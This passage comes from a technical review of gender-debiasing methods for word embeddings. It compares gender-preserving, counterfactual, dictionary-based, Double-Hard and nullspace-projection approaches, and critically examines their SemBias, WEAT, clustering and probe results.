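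None of the four formulas treats neutral words differently from stereotypical ones, so the four groups of words receive three treatments. The same penalties apply to "table" and "nurse", and "nurse" moves further only because it starts further from gender-neutral.

### Why reconstruction gets 10,000 times the weight

The total loss is a weighted sum, with a weight of 1.0 for reconstruction and 0.0001 for each of the other losses:

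$$L=L_r+0.0001\,(L_f+L_m+L_g)$$

Kaneko and Bollegala chose these weights using a development set of 80 words, 20 from each group. Raising the three small weights made reconstruction worse, which they took as a sign that accurate reconstruction is important for debiasing. A code that loses too much of the original is useless for other tasks.

An invented example shows how strongly these weights limit the encoder. Suppose $v_g$ is (1, 0) and the code for "nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8). Its gender loss is 0.36, which the weight reduces to 0.000036. Moving the code to (0, 0.8) eliminates this loss. But if the decoder's copy of "nurse" was perfect before the move and is off by more than 0.006 afterwards, the total loss increases.

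Training therefore removes gender from this direction only where the decoder can still rebuild the original vector almost exactly. The original vector for "nurse" leans towards "she", so if the decoder can rebuild it from the code, the code must still contain that lean, perhaps in a form that a cosine with $v_g$ doesn't detect. Perfect reconstruction is incompatible with complete removal of a stereotype, and the loss gives reconstruction more weight.

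### What SemBias measures

Kaneko and Bollegala's main test was SemBias, the analogy test that Zhao and colleagues built for Gender-Neutral GloVe. Each item has four word pairs. One pair differs in gender by definition ("waiter" and "waitress"), one by stereotype ("doctor" and "nurse"), and two have no gender relation ("dog" and "cat", "cup" and "lid"). For each pair, the test subtracts one word's vector from the other's, then selects the pair whose difference has the highest cosine similarity with "he" minus "she". With a good embedding, this is the definitional pair. Random guessing would select the definitional pair 25% of the time, the stereotypical pair 25% and one of the unrelated pairs 50%.

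Combining 22 definitional pairs with 20 stereotypical ones gives 440 items. These are far from independent, since each stereotypical pair appears in 22 items and can alone move the score by up to 5 points. The methods also train on the words in 20 of the definitional pairs, so Zhao and colleagues report a separate score for the 40 items that use the other two. Each of those items counts for 2.5 points of that score.

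SemBias compares word pairs, and a stereotypical pair counts against an embedding only if it ranks above the definitional pair. A method can therefore improve its score by pushing "waiter" and "waitress" further apart while leaving "doctor" and "nurse" where they were. Gender-Neutral GloVe pushes definitional words apart in its reserved coordinate, which may be why it does much better than hard debiasing on SemBias even though its job titles keep a larger gender component.

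### How much of the improvement comes from debiasing?

These are the percentages that Kaneko and Bollegala reported. "Autoencoder only" is the same network trained without the three gender losses.

| Embedding | Definitional | Stereotypical | Neither | Definitional, 40 items | Stereotypical, 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 57.5 | 20.0 |
| GloVe, autoencoder only | 82.7 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 62.5 | 17.5 |
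| GloVe, gender-preserving | 84.3 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 65.0 | 15.0 |
| Gender-Neutral GloVe | 97.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 75.0 | 15.0 |
| Gender-Neutral GloVe, autoencoder only | 98.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 77.5 | 17.5 |
| Gender-Neutral GloVe, gender-preserving | 98.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 82.5 | 12.5 |

On plain GloVe, the full method lowers the stereotypical share from 10.9% to 8.0%, or from 48 items to 35. The autoencoder alone lowers it to 36, so the three gender losses account for only one of the thirteen items. They do more for the definitional pairs, which win 353 items at first, 364 after autoencoding and 371 with the full method. Those seven extra items give some support to Kaneko and Bollegala's conclusion that autoencoding alone doesn't consistently preserve gender information. The results don't support the other half of their claim, that the gender losses remove stereotypes from GloVe, and their table doesn't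 mark the fall to 8.0% as statistically significant.

Applying the method to Gender-Neutral GloVe gives the best result, largely because Gender-Neutral GloVe had only six stereotypical items to begin with. The full method reduces that to five. On the 40 items with unfamiliar pairs, it gains three definitional items and loses one stereotypical item.

An independent rerun also produced unfavorable results. In *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2020) ran the released code and counted 35 stereotypical items for the autoencoder alone and 36 for the full method. They also ran WEAT, the test that compares lists of words. The effect size for careers and families was 1.605 in the original GloVe, 1.569 after autoencoding and 1.567 after the full method. The two versions never differed by more than 0.014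 on the other four word lists in that test. Both nearly doubled the effect size for mathematics and art, from 0.49 to 0.97.

An autoencoder might reduce stereotypes by spreading word vectors more evenly. Kaneko and Bollegala (2020) proved in *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* that training an autoencoder automatically centres an embedding, as if the average vector had been subtracted from every word. Training also spreads the vectors more evenly. On a scale where 1 means that no direction dominates, a GloVe embedding went from 0.018 to 0.884. Centring can't explain the SemBias result, because subtracting the same vector from "doctor" and "nurse" leaves their difference unchanged. The paper tested word similarity, analogies and categories but not gender bias, so it doesn't show whether the more even spread explains the result.

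The comparison with hard debiasing is also uncertain. For hard debiasing of the same embedding, Zhao and colleagues reported 6.4% as stereotypical and 9.5% as "neither", but Kaneko and Bollegala's table swaps these figures. If 6.4% is the stereotypical share, hard debiasing beats their method on plain GloVe. In Shin and colleagues' rerun, the two methods were one item apart, at 8.4% and 8.2%.

### What happens to the rest of a word's meaning?

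To check that the method preserved other information, Kaneko and Bollegala compared cosines between word embeddings with human ratings of similarity. They noticed that embeddings can score higher on the standard benchmarks by matching some stereotypes. In one benchmark, people rate "sexy" as closer to "lady" and "girl" than to "man" and "guy". They therefore added mirror-image pairs, so that a benchmark containing "baby" and "mother" also contains "baby" and "father" with the same rating. They acknowledged that copying the rating was a stopgap, used because collecting new ratings would have been expensive. They also added few pairs, for example 122 to a benchmark of 3,000.

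These are the correlations with human ratings on the balanced benchmarks, multiplied by 100:

| Benchmark | GloVe | GloVe, autoencoder only | GloVe, gender-preserving | Gender-Neutral GloVe | Gender-Neutral GloVe, gender-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| Rubenstein–Goodenough | 75.5 | 76.8 | 75.5 | 73.7 | 72.2 |
| MTurk | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 65.5 | 67.4 |
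| Rare words | 37.5 | 35.8 | 34.8 | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| MEN | 72.6 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| SimLex | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |

Of the paper's two gender-preserving embeddings, the version built on Gender-Neutral GloVe scores best on five of the six balanced benchmarks and worst on Rubenstein–Goodenough. The version built on plain GloVe has the lowest score of all seven embeddings tested on five of the six. These results, from the paper's table, contradict its text, which says that the two perform best on all the balanced benchmarks. The plain GloVe version's losses are small, at most 2.7 points, so the weaker claim that it is comparable to GloVe is reasonable.

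Analogy accuracy followed a similar pattern, falling from 70.3% to 69.9% on the Google set and from 53.8% to 51.3% on a set of purely grammatical analogies. About half of the loss on the grammatical set came from the autoencoder alone.

Shin and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they used the embeddings in real tasks. The main accuracy score fell by 2.9% for labelling parts of speech, 2.1% for grouping words into phrases and 1.6% for finding names. Again, the autoencoder alone caused about the same drops (2.9%, 2.1% and 1.7%). Hard debiasing lowered the score by 0.7% on the first task and by almost nothing on the other two. Kaneko and Bollegala's description of their embeddings as drop-in replacements for the originals looks optimistic for these tasks.

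### Neighbours that stay close

A word can be at a right angle to the gender direction and still have the same stereotyped neighbours. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, checked this by ranking the words closest to "nurse". In the original GloVe, "woman" was the 25th closest. It fell to 144th after hard debiasing and to 237th in Gender-Neutral GloVe, but rose to 16th after gender-preserving debiasing.

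Kumar and colleagues found that the method helped a system that resolves pronouns, narrowing the gap between its scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences from 30.2 points to 18.8. The narrower gap falls between Zhao and colleagues' results for hard debiasing and Gender-Neutral GloVe. Kumar and colleagues didn't test the autoencoder alone, so it isn't clear how much the gender losses contributed.

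Their own method, RAN-Debias, deals with neighbours directly. For each word to be debiased, it looks for a new vector $w_d$ that minimises

$$F(w_d)=\tfrac18F_r+\tfrac68F_a+\tfrac18F_n$$

$F_r$ uses only those of the word's 100 nearest neighbours that get more than 5% of their similarity to the word from gender. It is the average absolute cosine between their vectors and the new vector. $F_a$ grows as the new vector moves away from the original, and $F_n$ is the absolute cosine between the new vector and the gender direction. For "nurse", $F_r$ pushes the new vector away from "woman" and "housekeeper", and $F_a$ keeps it near "midwife".

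"Woman" dropped to 97th among the neighbours of "nurse", while "midwife" stayed second. On SemBias, the method scored 92.8% definitional, 1.1% stereotypical and 6.1% neither. On WinoBias, the system's score rose from 46.0 to 61.8 on anti-stereotypical sentences and fell from 76.2 to 61.4 on stereotypical ones, leaving a gap of 0.4 points. The average hardly moved, so the system had apparently been relying on the stereotype, which helped on stereotypical sentences and hurt on the others.

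### Swapping a word's gender and taking the midpoint

Shin and colleagues also started from an autoencoder, but they split the code into two parts, 295 numbers for meaning and 5 for gender:

$$z=[z^s;\,z^g]$$

They call this separation latent disentanglement. Several losses produce it. One makes the meaning parts of paired words such as "king" and "queen" identical, so that the difference between them has to go into the gender part:

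$$L_{se}=\sum_{(w_f,w_m)\in\Omega}\|z^s_m-z^s_f\|^2$$

A classifier $C_r$ learns to predict from $z^g$ whether a word is masculine (1) or feminine (0), which keeps gender information in that part. Another network learns to predict $z^g$ from $z^s$, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. This adversarial training is meant to remove gender from the meaning part, $z^s$. Kaneko and Bollegala's losses have no such term, but their method also uses a reconstruction loss to keep the whole code faithful to the original.

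The next stage creates a counterfactual, a version of each neutral word with the opposite gender. A generator changes $z^g$ to a new value $\neg z^g$ under this loss:

$$L_{mo}=\sum_{w\in V_n}\big(C_r(\neg z^g)-(1-C_r(z^g))\big)^2$$

If the classifier gives "programmer" a score of 0.8, the swapped version should score 0.2. A second loss keeps the change as small as possible. An optional alignment loss makes the step from the decoded original $\hat w$ to the decoded counterfactual $\hat w_{cf}$ run parallel to the average difference between masculine and feminine words. A variant allows for curved gender differences. The debiased word is then the midpoint:

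$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\hat w+\hat w_{cf}}{2}$$

If "nurse" decodes to (−0.6, 0.8) and its counterfactual to (0.6, 0.8), the midpoint is (0, 0.8), the same result as subtraction. The two methods give different results when the swap also changes other coordinates or isn't an exact mirror image. Words on the feminine and masculine lists skip this step and keep their gender. Every other word is treated as neutral, so "bikini" keeps its gender only if it is on one of the lists.

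With straight alignment, the method scored 100% on SemBias, including the 40 items with unfamiliar pairs. The WEAT effect size for careers and families fell from 1.605 to −0.089. The curved version did worse on SemBias (92.0% definitional and 3.4% stereotypical) but better on the practical tasks, where it lowered performance by 0.1% on parts of speech and essentially not at all on the others.

The results were less favorable when Shin and colleagues asked 18 people to rate 84 analogies that the embeddings had completed, such as "man is to woman as boss is to ___."

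| Embedding | Free of gender bias | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.447 | 0.875 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.491 | 0.652 |
| Gender-Neutral GloVe, gender-preserving | 0.328 | 0.421 |
| Counterfactual, straight alignment | 0.644 | 0.683 |
| Counterfactual, curved alignment | 0.615 | 0.744 |

Judges rated the embedding with a perfect SemBias score the least biased, but its rating was well short of 1 and it made noticeably less sense than the original. They rated gender-preserving debiasing on top of Gender-Neutral GloVe the most biased, worse than untreated GloVe, even though it scored 98.4% on SemBias. The ratings varied a lot, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.24, so small differences mean little. But this mismatch is too large to dismiss as variation, and it suggests that SemBias is a poor guide to what people notice.

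The older method also worked poorly in Korean. On Shin and colleagues' Korean translation of SemBias, gender-preserving debiasing raised the stereotypical share from 7.5% to 15.6% and lowered the definitional share from 80.4% to 55.9%. The counterfactual method with straight alignment reduced the stereotypical share to 2.4%. In Spanish, it roughly halved the stereotypical share to 9.1%, but unrelated pairs scored highest more often, so the definitional share fell from 71.0% to 69.3%.

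### Using a dictionary instead of word lists

All these methods require someone to list gendered words. *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) instead uses WordNet definitions to describe what each word should mean. The method isn't specific to gender, so it can in principle reduce racial and age bias at the same time.

It first turns a word's definition into a vector *s*(*w*), a weighted average of the embeddings of the words in the definition, with common words counting for less. An encoder then learns from three losses:

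$$J_c=\|w-D_c(E(w))\|^2,\qquad J_d=\|s(w)-D_d(E(w))\|^2$$

$$J_a=\big(E(\varphi)\cdot E(w)\big)^2,\qquad \varphi=w-(w\cdot\hat s)\,\hat s$$

$J_c$ is the usual reconstruction loss. $J_d$ trains a second decoder to recover the definition from the same code. In $J_a$, $\hat s$ is the definition vector scaled to length 1, and φ is what remains of the word vector after subtracting its component along the definition. The loss treats this remainder as bias and pushes the code away from it.

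That is a very broad notion of bias. If the cosine between a word and its definition is 0.5, the remainder holds three quarters of the word's squared length, and much of it will be ordinary knowledge that a one-line definition leaves out. The definition vector may not be neutral, because it is built from the same biased embeddings.

The two new losses get weights of only 0.00001 each, against 0.99998 for reconstruction. Kaneko and Bollegala explain that the losses differ in scale and that the small terms still contribute significantly. But multiplying the weights by the authors' own scale factors still leaves reconstruction counting about 24 times as much as $J_a$ and 1,900 times as much as $J_d$. This may be because they chose the weights by searching for the combination with the lowest total loss. Such a search puts nearly all the weight on whichever loss is smallest, which here was reconstruction.

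The effects on gender are correspondingly small. On SemBias, the stereotypical share fell from 13.4% to 12.3% for word2vec, from 12.0% to 11.4% for a GloVe embedding trained on web text, and from 5.5% to 4.3% for fastText, another static embedding. Each drop amounts to between three and five items out of 440. WEAT scores for the association of men with mathematics and science rather than art fell for word2vec and fastText but rose for GloVe, from 0.43 to 0.82 for mathematics and from 1.21 to 1.44 for science. The paper doesn't report SemBias scores for the autoencoder alone, which would have been useful given the 2019 results.

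GloVe's score on the MEN word-similarity benchmark rose from 67.7 to 76.7. Kaneko and Bollegala credit this gain to the information in the definitions, but their 2020 paper had reached 74.8 from the same starting point by autoencoding alone.

An, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Learning Bias-reduced Word Embeddings Using Dictionary Definitions*, moved the idea into GloVe's training, using losses that pull each word's embedding towards its definition.

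Dictionary definitions can also contain stereotypes. After debiasing, a few occupations still leaned strongly towards "she", and Kaneko and Bollegala traced this to WordNet. Its definitions of "homemaker" include "a wife who manages a household while her husband earns the family income", and one of its definitions of "nurse" is "a woman who is the custodian of children." The latter is the old sense of a nursemaid, but it still affected the result because the method joined all of a word's definitions together and a static embedding has only one vector for "nurse". Using only the most common sense would avoid the problem with "nurse", but it worked slightly less well overall on SemBias.

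### Who decides that "bikini" is feminine?

Kaneko and Bollegala wrote that one would expect "beard" to be associated with male nouns and "bikini" with female ones, and that a recommendation system could use these associations. They defined stereotypical words as those with an unfair gender bias. An algorithm can't learn from text alone which associations are unfair. "Bikini" and "nurse" both lean towards women, reflecting real patterns in who wears bikinis and who works as a nurse. Distinguishing between them requires a judgement about harm, because assuming that a nurse is a woman can disadvantage people at work, while assuming that a bikini shopper is a woman usually does less damage.

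The people who compile the word lists decide which gender associations are unfair, often without discussing individual words. All 166 words in the stereotypical group are occupations, so the network had no training examples showing whether the links between women and "gossip", or men and "aggressive", are unfair. The encoder may treat such words like occupations or leave them alone, depending on how it generalises.

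Kumar and colleagues tried to make the choice of which words keep their gender less subjective by using dictionaries. A word keeps its gender if more than half of the dictionaries define it with a word such as "man" or "girl". They used two, WordNet and the Oxford dictionary, so both definitions must meet this condition. Names keep their gender automatically. The rule protected 47,912 words and sent 274,724 for debiasing. Kumar and colleagues give "beard" and "bikini" as examples of the kinds of word it should protect. On 704 test words, the rule was right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for the classifier used in hard debiasing, but it missed almost one in five gendered words. The test answers came from earlier researchers' lists, so the score measures agreement with those lists.

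Deciding which words should keep their gendered meaning takes judgment. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted "beard" as a hard case, whereas Kumar and colleagues protect it. Neither choice suits every application. A clothes shop might want to keep the link between "bikini" and women when it guesses what to show a new visitor, but drop it when a man has just searched for one, which a single fixed vector doesn't allow.

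In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) draws on queer studies to argue that methods based on word vectors depend on a "binary thinking" that goes beyond the assumption of two genders and limits how well the methods can work. Gender-preserving debiasing is open to this criticism because it has one regressor for feminine words and one for masculine words, and because it requires every link between a word and a gender to be either legitimate or unfair.

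## Is the bias removed, or only hidden from the test?

Hard debiasing sets the projection of "nurse" on the gender direction to zero. Researchers also use that projection to measure bias, so the method is certain to score well. Gonen and Goldberg argued in 2019 that this success is mostly superficial, because the projection is a good indicator of a word's gender association but not the association itself, which remains after the projection is removed. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which people also associate with women.

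### Most distances stay the same

The four example vectors that hard debiasing neutralised show the problem. All four now have a gender projection of zero, but their cosines with one another still follow the old pattern:

| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, receptionist | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| engineer, captain | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| nurse, engineer | −0.36 | 0 |
| nurse, captain | −0.18 | 0.28 |
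| receptionist, engineer | −0.18 | 0.28 |
| receptionist, captain | −0.02 | 0.54 |

Anyone sorting these words by similarity would still put "nurse" with "receptionist" and "engineer" with "captain".

Distances in real embeddings usually change much less than in this example. The dot product of two words is the sum of a part along the gender direction *g* and a part from everything else:

$$w\cdot v=(w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)+w_\perp\cdot v_\perp$$

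Subtracting the gender direction from two word vectors removes only the product of their projections onto that direction from their dot product. Occupations in the Google News embedding have an average projection of about 0.08, so the dot product of two typical occupations falls by about 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. Rescaling the vectors afterwards makes little difference.

### Recovering gender from debiased vectors

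Gonen and Goldberg tested the hard-debiased Google News embedding and Gender-Neutral GloVe. They dropped the words that each method treats as gendered, such as "mother" and "queen". They then labelled each remaining word male or female by its projection in an ordinary embedding, and checked whether they could still recover the label from the debiased vectors.

The clustering test takes the 500 words that originally leaned furthest towards "he" and the 500 that leaned furthest towards "she". The k-means algorithm sorts them into two groups without using the "he" and "she" labels. It places two centre points, assigns each word to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. If no trace of gender remained, the groups would match the labels for about 50% of the words.

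The neighbour test counts how many of a word's nearest neighbours had a male bias before debiasing, then correlates that count with the word's own original bias. Gonen and Goldberg ran it on the whole vocabulary and on a list of professions.

A classifier was trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and then used to predict the gender of the other 4,000. It could draw curved boundaries, so it could use more than a single direction.

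| Test | Google News | After hard debiasing | GloVe | Gender-Neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Every score fell but stayed well above chance. The classifier result is the most worrying for practical uses. Gonen and Goldberg dismissed stereotyped analogies as "party tricks" and pointed instead to programs that screen résumés. A program trained on past decisions that favoured men can learn to prefer words that merely suggest a man, then extend that preference to similar words it has not seen.

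When three WEAT comparisons were repeated using male and female names, both embeddings still linked male names with careers, mathematics and science, and female names with family and the arts. All six results were statistically significant, although one only narrowly (p = 0.047).

This is the weakest of their tests. A p-value doesn't show how much bias remains, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found flaws in WEAT. WEAT scores a neutral word as equally close to two attribute words only if those two words are equally common in the training text. The choice of words can also decide the result. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". That example has one word per list, which forces the effect size to its maximum in one direction or the other, and lists of eight names are harder to manipulate.

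Ethayarajh and colleagues accepted that the clusters survive. They explained that their proof that projection works covers only the word pairs that define the gender direction, so it does not guarantee that projection removes every trace of gender.

### Double-Hard Debias: removing another component first

Wang and colleagues remove one other component before hard debiasing to keep word frequency from distorting the gender direction. They choose it from the directions in which the embedding varies most, because earlier research had found that these largely reflect how common words are.

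The method first subtracts the average vector μ from every word and uses principal component analysis to find the strongest directions. It then tries them one at a time. For each candidate *u*, it computes

$$w'=(w-\mu)-\big((w-\mu)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

Double-Hard Debias tests candidate directions one at a time. It removes a direction from the word embeddings, applies hard debiasing, clusters the 500 most male and 500 most female words, and records how well the clusters match gender. It then removes the direction that gave the lowest match from the whole vocabulary and applies ordinary hard debiasing. That direction was the second strongest in GloVe and the eighth strongest in the Google News embedding.

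These are the clustering accuracies for GloVe embeddings, in percent, with 100, 500 or 1,000 words per gender:

| Embedding | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gender-Neutral GloVe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Gender-Neutral GloVe without the gender coordinate | 100.0 | 99.7 | 88.5 |
| Gender-preserving | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gender-preserving on Gender-Neutral GloVe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
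| Hard debiasing | 59.0 | 62.1 | 68.1 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 51.5 | 55.5 | 59.5 |

Double-Hard Debias gets close to chance on the clustering test, but the comparison favours it because the method uses that test to choose which direction to drop, on largely the same words as in the middle column. That step doesn't check word frequency, so removing the direction might help for some other reason. On WEAT, which played no part in the choice, the effect size for careers and families was 1.53, against 1.55 for hard debiasing and 1.81 for untreated GloVe. The method's much narrower WinoBias gap is stronger independent evidence. Accuracy on ordinary analogies barely changed, at 70.4% against 70.8% for GloVe, so the method didn't lower the clustering score by damaging the embedding.

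### Gender-preserving debiasing leaves the clusters intact

Kaneko and Bollegala did not run these tests in their 2019 paper. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the words in Kaneko and Bollegala's embedding separated perfectly by gender at every size tested, as they did in untreated GloVe.

*A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (2019) ran the other tests on it as well. The paper also introduced half-sibling regression, which predicts each neutral word's vector from the vectors of gendered words and subtracts the prediction. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (2021) added two related methods, the better of which, P-DeSIP, appears in the last row here:

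| Embedding | Clustering | Neighbours, all words | Neighbours, professions | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 99.8% |
| Gender-preserving | 100% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 99.8% |
| Gender-Neutral GloVe | 85.6% | 0.73 | 0.79 | 98.2% |
| Half-sibling regression | 94.1% | 0.64 | 0.68 | 90.6% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.5% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 90.7% |
| P-DeSIP | 79.1% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 85.5% |

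Gender-preserving debiasing barely changes any of the scores. It doesn't seem to hide bias either, because it hardly reduces the words' projection onto the gender direction. The average projection fell from 0.0375 in GloVe to 0.0366, whereas hard debiasing cut it to 0.0007. This is consistent with a training objective in which reconstruction far outweighs the gender losses.

Shin and colleagues also ran the clustering and profession tests on several methods, including gender-preserving debiasing. The curved version of their own counterfactual method scored lowest on both tests.

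### The scores depend on who runs the test

Clustering scores vary widely between papers, even for the same method and number of words. Hard debiasing of the Google News embedding scored 92.5% in the original experiment and 74.3% when Wang and colleagues ran it. On GloVe, it scored 80.5% in one paper and 62.1% in another. Gender-Neutral GloVe scored 85.6% in the first of these papers and 100% in the second, so hard debiasing's lead over it was about 5 points in one and about 38 in the other. Wang and colleagues did not rescale vectors to length 1 before debiasing, which may account for some of the difference, since k-means is sensitive to vector length. A ten-point gap between two papers is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

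The classifier scores also vary. When Vargas and Cotterell neutralised every word, including gendered ones, their classifier reached only 70.2% on the Google News embedding and 75.7% on GloVe. The neighbour correlation for professions stayed at 0.675 in both embeddings.

In Dutch, hard debiasing had almost no effect on the clusters. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) found that clustering accuracy stayed at 100% and 99.9% in two embeddings. In a third, it fell from 61.1% to 60.5%, but the words in that embedding were hardly clustered by gender before debiasing.

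Gonen and Goldberg expected adversarial debiasing, which trains an embedding to stop a network from predicting gender, to do about as badly as hard debiasing. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) reports a clustering accuracy of 66% and a neighbour correlation of 0.431 for adversarial debiasing, against 88.9% and 0.693 for hard debiasing. But the embedding covered only 1,312 words, all learned from *Metamorphosis*, and Kenna did not check whether it was still useful after debiasing. Random vectors would pass both tests, so a low score means little without evidence that the debiased vectors still carry meaning.

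### Are the surviving clusters bias or ordinary meaning?

Nurses and caregivers do similar work, so the vectors for "nurse" and "caregiver" should be close regardless of the workers' gender. "Nurse" and "receptionist" have less in common, but both often appear in text about clinics and hospitals. The cosine of 0.96 in the four-vector example could reflect a shared stereotype, a shared workplace or both, and the vectors alone don't show which.

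The same doubt applies to the 1,000 words in the original clustering test. Those leaning furthest towards "he" included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", which would appear together in sports reports even if half the players were women. Those leaning furthest towards "she" included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which have the kind of link with women that gender-preserving debiasing is meant to keep. To score 50%, a method would have to break up these groups too. Gonen and Goldberg gave no estimate of how well the words would cluster in an embedding without stereotypes, so it isn't clear how much of the 92.5% is bias.

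The profession test is fairer to Kaneko and Bollegala's method because they put occupations among the words that should lose their gender information. The method lowered the correlation on this test only from 0.82 to 0.81, so preserving legitimate gender information doesn't explain the small drop.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had foreseen the problem in 2016 under the name "indirect bias". They wanted to keep football words together, and noted that "footballer" and "football" both lean male but are close for good reasons. They measured gender's share of a similarity as

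$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v}$$

For "nurse" and "receptionist" in the example, this is (0.9744 − 0.96) / 0.9744, or 1.5%. The formula counts only what lies along the gender direction, so the other 98.5% would count as ordinary meaning even if much of it were stereotype. The pair falls below the 5% threshold that Kumar and colleagues use, so their method would not act on it. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth for indirect bias.

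Some evidence comes from methods designed to stop classifiers from predicting gender. *Null It Out* (2020), which Gonen and Goldberg co-wrote, removed a series of learned directions from GloVe. The overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%, on a scale where 0 means no relation. Scores on a word-similarity benchmark rose, which suggests that ordinary meaning didn't depend on the broad split into male and female words. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reduced the overlap to 0.53% by subtracting only one direction, the difference between the average female-leaning word and the average male-leaning word. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) reported a clustering accuracy of 53% for a method aimed at the clusters themselves.

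Neighbours are harder to change. In *Null It Out*, the correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and a later method in *Shielded Representations* (2023) brought it down to 0.598. *Null It Out* gives a harmless reason why some of the correlation may remain. If science words originally leaned male, "chemist" will still count as male by its neighbours because it is close to other scientific professions. Bringing the correlation to zero might require moving "chemist" away from "physicist".

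A résumé screener trained on biased decisions can use any word that tends to appear in men's résumés, whether the association is a stereotype or a fact, such as who plays which sport. Removing every such cue would also remove information about people's experience.

Clusters are also a poor guide to how a system handles pronouns. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gender-Neutral GloVe clustered perfectly by gender but had a smaller WinoBias gap than hard debiasing. Half-sibling regression left 94.1% of words in the expected cluster but had a gap of only 2.0 points. WinoBias sentences contain an explicit "he" or "she", so links between occupations and pronouns matter most. A classifier reading a résumé with no pronouns has to rely on the indirect cues that survive in the clusters, and a small WinoBias gap doesn't rule out bias from those cues.

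## Can gender be made unreadable to any classifier?

Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could still separate debiased words that had originally leaned male from those that had leaned female. Researchers call a classifier that tests for hidden information a probe. One response to this result is to build the probe into the debiasing method and keep changing the embedding until the probe fails. It is difficult to make every probe fail while keeping the embedding useful.

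It is easy to stop a linear probe from reading gender in an embedding, but much harder to stop a nonlinear one. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use squares, absolute values and other nonlinear combinations of coordinates.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training removes an attribute while a network learns its main task. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested it on tweets. An encoder *h* turned each tweet *x* into a vector, and a classifier *c* used the vector to predict a task label *y*. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict a protected attribute *z*, such as the writer's gender, from the same vector:

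$$\min_{adv}\;L\big(adv(h(x)),z\big)$$

$$\min_{h,c}\;L\big(c(h(x)),y\big)-L\big(adv(h(x)),z\big)$$

*L* measures prediction error. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the adversary does badly.

In the gender experiment, the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. The data contained equal numbers of tweets by men and women, and the adversary's accuracy at predicting gender ended up at about chance, or 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it predicted gender with 58.5% accuracy. Without adversarial training, the accuracy was 60.1%, so the training had removed very little gender information. When the attribute was race, the adversary scored 49.0% and the fresh probe 56.0%.

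A likely reason is that the encoder changes at every step of training, so it can make the current adversary fail by rearranging the gender information instead of removing it. The fresh probe, however, learns from fixed vectors. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because fresh probes also do better than chance on the tweets used to train the encoder.

Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. Using five adversaries at once reduced gender recovery to 54.1%, while accuracy on the main task fell from 77.5% without an adversary to 74.3%. With ten, the model failed to learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should trust the adversary's score without checking it against a separately trained probe.

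### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* made the fresh probe part of the method. Its algorithm, iterative nullspace projection, starts from a set of vectors with gender labels:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender, and call its weights *w*.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along *w*.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until new classifiers do no better than guessing the larger group.

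The subtraction is the same as in hard debiasing, but here a classifier learns the direction *w* from thousands of labelled words, instead of a person choosing pairs such as "she" and "he". After the subtraction, every vector has a zero component along *w*, so the old classifier gives them all the same score. The nullspace in the name is the set of vectors that score zero.

The four words from the hard-debiasing example show why this matters. Their gender projections are all zero, but a linear classifier with weights (0, −1, 1) still separates them perfectly. It gives "nurse" and "receptionist" −1 and −0.68, and "engineer" and "captain" 1 and 0.68. Removing that direction as well gives:

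| Word | After hard debiasing | After one more projection |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| receptionist | (0, 0.96, 0.28) | (0, 0.62, 0.62) |
| engineer | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
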